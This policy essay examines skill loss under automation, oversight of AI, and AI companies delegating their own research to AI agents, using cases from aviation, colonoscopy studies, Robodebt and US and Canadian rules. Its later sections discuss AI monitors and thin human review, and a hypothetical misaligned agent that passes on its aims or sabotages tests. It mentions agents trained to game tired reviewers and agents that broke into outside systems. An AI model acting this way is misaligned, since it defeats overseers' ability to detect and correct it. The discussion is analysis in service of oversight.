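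*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested which skills fade by putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator without the automation. The pilots' handling of the aircraft had held up fairly well, even though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that computers normally do for them, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, but the result suggests that practice should include working out what is going on, as well as moving the controls.

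US rules require airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from stalls and to fly manually with unreliable airspeed, the problem the Air France crew failed to handle. For everyday flights, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) only advises manual flying. Since January 2013 it has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, warning that constant use of the autopilot could weaken their ability to recover from trouble. Its fuller guidance, published in 2022, is also advisory. In 2016 the transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

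### Whether one pilot is enough

American and European rules require at least two pilots on an airliner. Long flights carry three or four so they can take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would let an airline fly some of those routes with two pilots instead of three. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus was working on this with the airline Cathay Pacific. A later step would be to have a single pilot for the whole flight.

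The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas and published the findings in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could adequately show that flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. A lone pilot might fall ill or doze off, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. A pilot who has just woken up may also need several minutes to think clearly, by which time the Air France aircraft would have hit the sea.

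Pilots' unions, which have an interest in a rule that requires more pilots, had campaigned against the change, while manufacturers and airlines stood to save money from it. EASA did not have to decide whose forecast was better, because the rule stays in place until someone demonstrates that a smaller crew is just as safe. This burden of proof protected the limit from cost pressure. The protection may not last, because EASA's findings concern current cockpits. The agency next turned to technology that could help two pilots and might later strengthen the case for one.

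The staffing rule guarantees a second person but doesn't ensure that person is skilled. Air France 447 had two pilots at the controls when it stalled, and the captain returned to the cockpit before it hit the water, but the three of them did not recover the aircraft.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a 2026 survey of US health workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). The best-known evidence on this risk comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

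Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who averaged almost 28 years' experience, worked in both periods.

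The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Fortune (2025) reported that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, who suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on AI.

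This observational study used past records. The days with AI were chosen at random, but the date the clinics introduced it was not, so any other change that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. He also doubted that experts could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

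Chance may have contributed too. The clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which can happen because an unusually good period tends to be followed by an ordinary one. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

Detection was also lower than expected on AI days. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had kept their old skill and AI had helped that much, they would have found adenomas in about 36% of patients on AI days. They found them in 25.3%, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Either they searched less carefully on AI days too, or something else, such as the heavier workload, lowered detection on all days.

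### Studies that found no loss

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Two other colonoscopy studies looked for a loss and found none.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. In Japan, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, installed AI in half of one centre's examination rooms and tracked detection in both halves for three years. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53.

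| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctors** | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 7 were inexperienced | 53 |
| **Examinations in the main analysis** | 1,443 | 5,013 | 4,712 |
| **When researchers measured detection without AI** | While the clinics used AI on other days | Before AI and after its removal | While other rooms had AI |
| **Result** | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | No decline |

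Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary. Doctors may search less carefully when they expect to have AI's help again soon, and recover once it is permanently removed. The Japanese result fits this explanation less well, since AI remained in use there throughout. However, three years is long enough for doctors to improve with experience, which could hide a loss of skill.

The Norwegian study also does not rule out a loss of skill. Its experienced doctors found polyps in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% afterwards, but given the margin of error, the true rate afterwards could be as low as roughly 23%. AI had not improved these doctors' results while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it. Together, the three studies show that experienced doctors do not always lose skill when they use AI, but not whether some do.

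Some old skills may not be worth preserving. Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, used to worry that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery could not open an abdomen if something went wrong. Surgeons later learned to handle many such complications without opening the abdomen, he said. But those surgeons had gained another way to handle complications before they lost the old skill. A hospital whose doctors cannot work without AI has no such replacement if the AI fails.

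### When overseeing AI weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. An AI agent produces long plans and records of actions faster than its supervisor can read them. The supervisor starts approving them based on how they look, practises the underlying work less, and gradually loses track of what the agent is doing.

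Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, they may train agents to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agents would then get better at passing review without getting better at the task. The paper offers this as a possible mechanism and does not test it.

Their remedies include:

- regular work without AI, so that people keep the skills they need to judge it;
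- rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, with enforced breaks;
- recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI's;
- planted errors, with a break or retraining for reviewers who miss them;
- reviewers who do not benefit from approval and have no output targets to meet.

Planting errors, as Anthropic did to test human approval in Claude Code, would show whether the other remedies are working. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that they may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

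The paper argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence is people's own accounts of losing attention. It considers the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, and replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt.

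The Polish study raises a harder problem for these remedies because its doctors already rotated between AI and unaided work. After AI was introduced, they still did almost half of their examinations without it. If AI did cause their results to fall, regular unaided practice failed to prevent it. Practice may help people remember how to do a job without keeping them attentive to it.

### What it costs to keep people capable

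Suppose a power company has each of its 100 operators spend 5% of working hours on manual practice. That equals five full-time posts, or $750,000 a year if each post costs $150,000. The company recovers part of that if the operators do useful work while practising.

Now suppose that operators have to take over from the AI once every 20 years on average. The company then spends an average of $15 million on practice per failure, so practice is worthwhile if it reduces the damage from each failure by more than that. But a blackout mostly hurts customers. If the company bears only a third of the damage, it profits from practice only when practice prevents more than $45 million in total damage per failure. If practice prevents between $15 million and $45 million, society gains but the company loses money.

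Better AI makes this problem worse by making failures rarer. If failures happen once in 50 years, the company spends $37.5 million on practice between them, and that practice must prevent $112.5 million in damage to pay for itself. The company so has less reason to keep its operators ready when they are also getting less experience on the job.

Practice is also easy to cut. A manager who cancels it saves five salaries this year, and nothing gets visibly worse until the AI fails, perhaps after she has left. A rival that has already cancelled practice can charge less, and customers cannot see the difference until there is a blackout.

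A company could also keep the 5% rule but dismiss most of its operators. With 20 left, practice would take only as many hours as one full-time job. Even if all 20 were excellent, they could not do the work of 100 in an emergency, when operators might have to drive to dozens of substations to close breakers. Preserving capacity therefore requires a minimum number of operators as well as practice hours.

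Licences, drills and minimum staffing help because they turn a hidden loss into something an inspector can see.

| Requirement or advice | Binding? | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Certified operators in grid control rooms | Yes | Certificates, compared with the shift roster |
| Yearly test of backup grid control | Yes | Date, length and result of the test |
| Human approval and manual fallback for AI in industrial control | No | Only what the company chooses to record |
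| Simulator training for stalls and unreliable airspeed | Yes | Training records |
| Hand-flying on ordinary flights | No | Flight data, if anyone analyses it |
| Two pilots on an airliner | Yes | Whether there are two pilots |

The binding requirements are mostly easy to check, but each can fail to establish whether staff could work without the AI. An operator may have passed a certification test and kept up her training but still be unable to run the grid by hand. A company can rehearse for a scheduled drill. An unannounced drill without the AI would reveal more, but it should take place in a simulator because it could be dangerous on a live grid or a passenger flight.

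Clinics have less existing practice to build on. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills. One option is to switch the AI off on random days, as the Polish clinics did, and record how each doctor performs. But the doctors there averaged only 34 unaided examinations each in three months after AI arrived. A doctor whose true rate of finding adenomas is 28% would expect to find them in nine or ten of those patients, but could easily find them in seven or twelve by chance. A hospital would need much longer than three months to tell whether a particular doctor was getting worse.

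Practising without AI can also harm patients. With AI, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients, compared with 31.9% before they had it, so they could miss more polyps on a day without it. A hospital could instead test doctors on recorded examinations that contain known adenomas. That would still take up their time, but no patient would have to be examined without AI.

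## Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

Practising without AI keeps people able to take work back, but somebody also has to consider whether they should. Organisations seldom do this when a system seems to be working, so some rules require them to. These rules differ in what happens if nobody makes a decision.

Suppose the furniture maker's board is supposed to reconsider its AI purchasing system every December, and one year it is too busy.

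| Rule | What happens if the board does nothing | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Permission expires unless the board renews it | The system stops buying | Anyone who wants to keep delegating |
| The board must review the system | The system keeps buying | Anyone who wants to stop delegating |
| The firm must stop using the system if it fails a review | The system keeps buying | A reviewer who finds the fault, then a manager who switches the system off |

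An expiry date leaves the work of renewal to the people who benefit from delegating. But a useful system may stop because someone forgot a form, so organisations are tempted to make renewal easy, and it can then become a formality. A duty to review is less likely to disrupt daily business, but it changes nothing by itself. The yearly review that President Trump ordered for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is an example. A duty to stop using a system that fails is stronger in principle, but the people who must declare the failure are often the ones who chose the system.

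### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had no expiry date and continued for more than four years despite repeated warnings. From 2015 the government used software to look for people who had received too much welfare. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year, then honestly claimed benefits while out of work, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. Unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old, the government demanded money back. The software replaced checks that staff had made by hand, though it used simple arithmetic rather than AI.

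In July 2023 a royal commission reported on the warnings the government had received. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled the same way in several cases, and the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The national ombudsman investigated that year, but the commission found that officials misled the ombudsman's office. In 2018 a law firm concluded that the method was unlawful, and officials left its advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when a court case was about to test it.

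By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021. The commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and calculated that it had cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved. The commission also heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

An expiry date would have meant that somebody had to sign each renewal of the scheme. It would not have made officials honest, and ministers who were counting on the savings might have renewed the scheme anyway. But if the rules had also required a published legal opinion, officials could hardly have hidden the lawyers' doubts.

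### Canada's scheduled reviews

Canada relies mainly on compulsory review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* governs federal decisions about matters such as benefits, permits and immigration. Unlike the Pentagon's directive, it covers software that only advises. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that software is covered even if it only gives an officer a score or a summary of an applicant's file, and that pilots are covered if they affect real people. The directive does not bind the tax agency or the armed forces, and it exempts systems from before April 2020 unless a department significantly modifies them.

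Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire when they start designing an automated decision system and again before they use it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the percentage scored places the system at one of four impact levels. Under the 2023 text of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a system at Level I or II may decide alone. A person must make the final decision at Level III (above 50%) and Level IV (above 75%). A Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

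A department can lower the level by taking precautions. If it scores at least 80% on 41 further questions about matters such as consultation and audit trails, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 90 points scores 53%, which is Level III. The deduction leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, so the system drops to Level II and may make decisions without a person. The precautions may well make the system safer, but they do not give an applicant someone who can notice that her case is unusual. The tool's instructions also require departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know which is correct, so a department that knows less about its system can get a lower risk score.

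Departments must review each assessment on a schedule they choose, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Under the 2023 text, a department does not have to switch a system off if a review is late, and the Treasury Board decides the consequences of a breach.

The directive is also subject to review, but the government fell behind its first timetable. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) scheduled a review every six months from April 2019, which would have meant eight by April 2023. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists three in that period. The 2023 version of the directive lengthened the interval to two years. The third review led to substantive changes, extending the directive's scope and strengthening its transparency rules.

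It is harder to tell how well departments comply. The 2024 document proposed that a senior official confirm compliance to the Secretariat before a department uses a system, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary. Neither was required at the time, five years after the directive took effect.

### The American duty to stop

In April 2025, the US government ordered its agencies to switch off AI that does not meet its rules. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued the order as memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, among other things. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow the rules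 for high-impact AI.

Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and train its operators. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. They must include a fail-safe only "when practicable". If a system did not meet these requirements by April 3, 2026, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it.

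An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing and certify every year that it is still valid, whereas the Pentagon's waivers for autonomous weapons have no set end date. But the officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. The memorandum sets one automatic expiry date, five years after its issue, which applies to a council of these officers rather than to any AI system.

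### What agencies did at the deadline

Before the memorandum, Congress's audit office, GAO, found that 10 of 23 federal agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 AI uses that agencies reported for 2025. Over 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

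One was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. They began using it in May 2025, according to FedScoop. MeriTalk later reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished the app's impact assessment or developed a fail-safe.

The deadline had some effect. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every AI use that did not meet the requirements, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs supplied the missing information for 90 high-impact systems and took four others out of operation.

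Other agencies changed how they classified their systems instead. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact. Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory about three months late, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the changes. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published. ICE relabelled its licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, as a pilot, and pilots of limited size and length are exempt. ICE also retired a tool that had scored immigrants' likelihood of absconding since 2019, but it is unclear whether the rules prompted this.

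Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop identified one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department did not even classify as high-impact. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required agencies to report each waiver within 30 days and publish a summary. Reclassifying a system is easier, because it removes all the requirements and needs no yearly renewal. Some reclassifications are surely correct, since a document search tool may not make any decisions. But the official who decides how to classify a tool often works for the agency that wants to use it.

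In August 2026 the government's personnel office widened this route. It advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the evidence and the AI's logic supplies a separate justification for the decision. That is sound if the official does so. If the official only skims the AI's summary, oversight is nominal, and the agency has also excused itself from the monitoring that might have revealed the problem.

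### Section 702 from 2008 to 2024

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, offers a longer record of what expiry dates do. It lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans, which the FBI can search. Congress gave the power an expiry date and has renewed it three times, each time for a limited number of years.

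| Renewal | New expiry date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | None |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | The FBI needs a court order to read search results about Americans in some criminal cases |
| April 2024 | April 20, 2026 | Stricter rules for FBI searches, but more companies must assist with surveillance |

The first renewal was close to routine. The second followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance, but its main reform, a court-order requirement, achieved little, since official reports for the next several years recorded no such orders. During the third, a proposal to require warrants for searches for information about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, and supporters of the law cut the renewal from five years to two to win enough votes.

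FBI searches for Americans' data fell from about 3 million in 2021 to 119,000 in 2022 and 57,000 in 2023. The FBI had changed its software so that agents no longer searched this material by default. It made the change after reviews found repeated misuse and as the 2023 expiry date approached, so the expiry date can explain only part of the drop.

The threat of expiry was also weaker than it looked. Congress passed short extensions when it missed its deadlines in 2017 and 2023. In April 2024 the surveillance court had just approved another year of collection, which could have continued even if the law had lapsed.

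Congress did let another surveillance power, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, lapse in March 2020. The National Security Agency had used it to collect Americans' phone records, but had already shut that programme down because it produced little of value. Officials called Section 702 indispensable, and through 2024 Congress never refused to renew it. Its expiry date gave critics regular chances to bargain over conditions, which a permanent law would not have done, but it never came close to ending the surveillance.

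### When it is too late to refuse

Section 702 was valuable to its users from the start, but an AI system can become indispensable simply because an organisation stops employing people who could do the work. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, a technology manager at the Agriculture Department, said his agency no longer had the resources for human approval. He proposed giving AI agents minimal privileges and monitoring them continuously. That is a reasonable way to manage with fewer staff, but if a later review went badly, the agency might have to choose between renewing the system and leaving the work undone.

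Suppose the furniture maker's board finds that its purchasing system wastes $150,000 a year. While the three buyers still work there, returning the work to them would cost $50,000, so the board should refuse to renew the system. Once they have left, hiring and training replacements costs $400,000, which takes almost three years to recover. A board that looks only a year ahead will then renew the system, though it would have refused on the same evidence while the buyers were still there.

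The best protection is to test the fallback before every renewal by having people do the work without the AI for long enough to show that they still can. Canada's 2023 text requires a continuity plan for Level III and IV systems in case they become unavailable, but it does not require a test. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed dropping the plan requirement because the government's security policy already covered continuity. An untested plan may depend on skills that have decayed or staff who have left. If a test fails, the board could renew the permission only for as long as it takes to rebuild the fallback, and give the system no new tasks in the meantime.

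The board must also decide early enough to act on a refusal. If the furniture maker needs nine months to hire and train buyers and the permission expires in December, the board would have to decide by March whether to renew it.

Refusing a renewal is less disruptive when each permission covers less work. An agency could give each regional office's permission its own expiry date, so that refusing one renewal would affect only part of the work and staff elsewhere could help. The agency could also renew a system on narrower terms, as the FBI did when it changed the default search.

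Someone who does not benefit from the system should decide whether to renew it and publish the reasons. The same rule should apply to decisions to label a system a pilot or not high-impact. Otherwise, agencies will use those labels to avoid the review.

Suppliers can make refusal difficult too. M-25-21 advises agencies to consider contract terms that prevent vendor lock-in. Canada's 2023 text requires departments to keep every released version of the proprietary software they use. The requirement is mainly for audits, but it could also let a department go back to an earlier version after a bad update. It would not help a department that wanted to stop using the software altogether.

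## AI companies handing their own research to AI

Few organisations depend on AI as heavily as the companies that develop it, and hardly any binding rules limit what these companies may delegate to it. Their AI agents write code, run experiments and help train new models. A company that gets more out of its agents than its rivals do will have better models sooner, and can use those models for the next round of research.

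*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, tracks how far AI companies have handed their own research to AI. Apollo tests AI models for signs of deception. The paper defines handoff as complete when AI agents develop their own successors and no person directs, reviews or authorises the work. It reports that leading companies expect complete handoff in 2027 or 2028.

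A company could unknowingly hand its research to a misaligned agent. The agent could pass its aims on to the next model, or sabotage the tests that would have exposed them, and the next model could do the same more skilfully. The company would already have given the agent an employee's access, so it would not have to seize anything. This scenario is still conjecture. The 2026 incidents that Pistillo and colleagues cite mostly involve agents breaking into outside systems, not corrupting their successors.

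### Doing, reviewing and deciding

Pistillo and colleagues separate three tasks a company can hand over to AI: doing the research, reviewing it, and deciding what to pursue or release. Their figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and each company chose what to publish and how to measure it.

AI has taken over most of the work itself. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase. Claude also "leads" 26% of the research work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while people supervise and approve the result. Anthropic says that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of the research it has measured. In November, agents in OpenAI's research organisation put in 5.7 workdays for every human workday.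 These figures don't measure how much the agents speed up progress, since an agent can spend a day on useless work.

People now review very little of what AI agents do inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies use other AI systems to monitor the agents, and people look at a small selection of what the monitors flag. At OpenAI, between one and ten in every 100,000 internal coding sessions went to a person for review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two of every thousand transcripts, so people read at most about one in a million.

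These figures cover only dedicated safety review, not engineers checking their own agents' work. Most transcripts are also harmless, and nobody needs to read them all. It is more worrying that people skip 99.95% of the transcripts that the monitors flag, relying on AI to filter and summarise them. At ten minutes each, reading every flagged transcript would occupy about 420 full-time reviewers, which would be expensive but possible for a leading AI company. Reading 1% of all transcripts would take at least 2,000 reviewers.

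AI companies have handed over decisions less than other parts of their research. The summary of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes companies as increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI, but its detailed evidence supports a smaller shift. People still set the broad direction of research, and senior staff and committees still make the most consequential decisions. Companies are beginning to hand smaller choices to AI. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful contribution was to set the overall direction.

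### Why human steps become the bottleneck

Suppose a research project has 100 steps, each of which takes a person one hour. If AI does 90 of them 20 times faster, those steps take 4.5 hours instead of 90. People still spend ten hours on the other ten, so the project takes 14.5 hours in total. That is about 6.9 times faster than before, and people's work accounts for 69% of the new total.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole runs faster by a factor of

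1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The table keeps the AI 20 times faster than people and changes only how many steps it does.

| Steps AI does | Total hours | Overall speed-up | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5 | 1.9 times | 95% |
| 90 | 14.5 | 6.9 times | 69% |
| 95 | 9.75 | 10.3 times | 51% |
| 99 | 5.95 | 16.8 times | 17% |
| 100 | 5 | 20 times | 0% |

The fewer steps people still do, the larger the share of the job's total time a company saves by handing more of them to AI. Handing over five more steps always saves 4.75 hours, which is 9% of the total time when people do half the steps and 33% when they do only ten. Faster AI can't replace handing over more steps, because while people keep ten steps, the job can never run more than ten times faster than it would if people did all of it.

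Companies will probably hand the review of research to AI before they hand over their largest decisions. People must review each piece of work as it arrives, whereas a company decides whether to release a major model only a few times a year. A committee that takes a week to decide on a release adds little to months of development. Under competitive pressure, a company may therefore keep the committee but remove most of the people who check the work it relies on. The committee's members would keep their formal authority, but most of their information would come from AI.

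The example exaggerates the pressure in some ways. One person can review an agent's work while other agents carry on, although supervising many agents leaves less attention for each. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so there is still plenty of waiting to eliminate. Experiments also need computing time, which a company cannot shorten by removing people. If AI did 80 steps, people did ten, and the other ten were computer runs, the job would take 24 hours. Handing the human steps to AI would then cut the time by 40%, compared with 66% in the original example.

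Even a modest gain matters if it lasts. Pistillo and colleagues cite the companies' expectation that an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help build their successors. In the game with two rivals, that would raise the reward for being the only one to delegate.

### What companies could have to reveal

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report on handoff in a standard form, either confidentially to the government or in the safety reports that some laws already require. They propose that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body, draw up the standard. Their measures mostly concern whether people still have real authority:

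- how many deliberately planted flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers;
- how long people take to review and fix a problem after an agent causes it;
- how much independence agents have in each kind of research, and how much computing power they can use without permission;
- which decisions the company reserves for people, and how often those people reject planted bad proposals;
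- every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

Planted flaws have precedents outside AI. US airport security adds images of fictitious weapons to the X-ray scans its staff are watching, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose contents only the examiner knows. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors in a similar way, but no company has published a comparable test of the people behind them. Apollo could gain business from a rule requiring such tests.

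Response times matter because agents keep working while people investigate. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If a large incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to read them all. A company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, but the new reviewers would have to learn the job during it.

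The list of reserved decisions would show whether a company limited delegation, and the planted proposals would show whether that limit worked. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

All this would reveal delegation but not restrict it. Outsiders would also need access to check the answers. In the most extensive independent assessment so far, the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's acceleration figures, but most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

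### Promises that companies can take back

The companies' policies barely specify which research decisions must stay with people. Anthropic is considering whether to require "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents do more of its research, but has not said which ones. OpenAI lists standards for the reliability of its human reviewers as future work. Neither is yet a limit that outsiders could hold the company to.

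In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. According to Time magazine, Anthropic now promises a delay only if its leaders think both that the company is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

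In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and its benefits are great. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He does want development to slow down, and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people.

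Critics doubt that Anthropic will make the sacrifices its own warnings call for. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cite the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. In October the journalist Shakeel Hashim made a related complaint about a leaked bill that Anthropic was circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than one already before Congress and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent.

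Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals soon caught up. But the same reasoning would justify dropping human review, or any other limit that rivals do not share. In the month it gave up the pause, Anthropic refused to drop its two exclusions in the Pentagon dispute, at great risk to its sales. A pause would instead have threatened its place among the leading developers. Competitive pressure may be hardest to resist when a limit slows the research itself.

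### Whether rivals may slow down together

If holding back alone is futile, the companies could agree to hold back together, but American competition law makes that risky. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to develop better products more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to limit supply. A safety motive may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

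Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, so the plaintiffs will need other evidence. But the threat of such lawsuits could discourage companies from discussing even modest limits. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

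Congress has allowed limited cooperation between companies before. A 2015 law lets them share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and a draft AI bill in June 2026 would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sharing warnings is easier to defend than agreeing to limit the pace of development, because it leaves every company free to compete. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about AI in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

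A law that slowed every company down would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same statute are not conspiring. Companies can also legally lobby for such a law together. The antitrust objection is therefore a good reason to set limits by law rather than by private agreement, but it is a weak argument against having limits at all.

In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the United States could start by pacing its own companies. It argues that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. The size of this effect would depend on how much China's progress relies on American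 work.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much they would regulate a company's own research.

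| Bill | Main requirements | Effect on delegation inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test models before internal or external use, and models must meet government standards | The regulator could require human oversight and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model | Little direct effect on a model that the company keeps for its own research |
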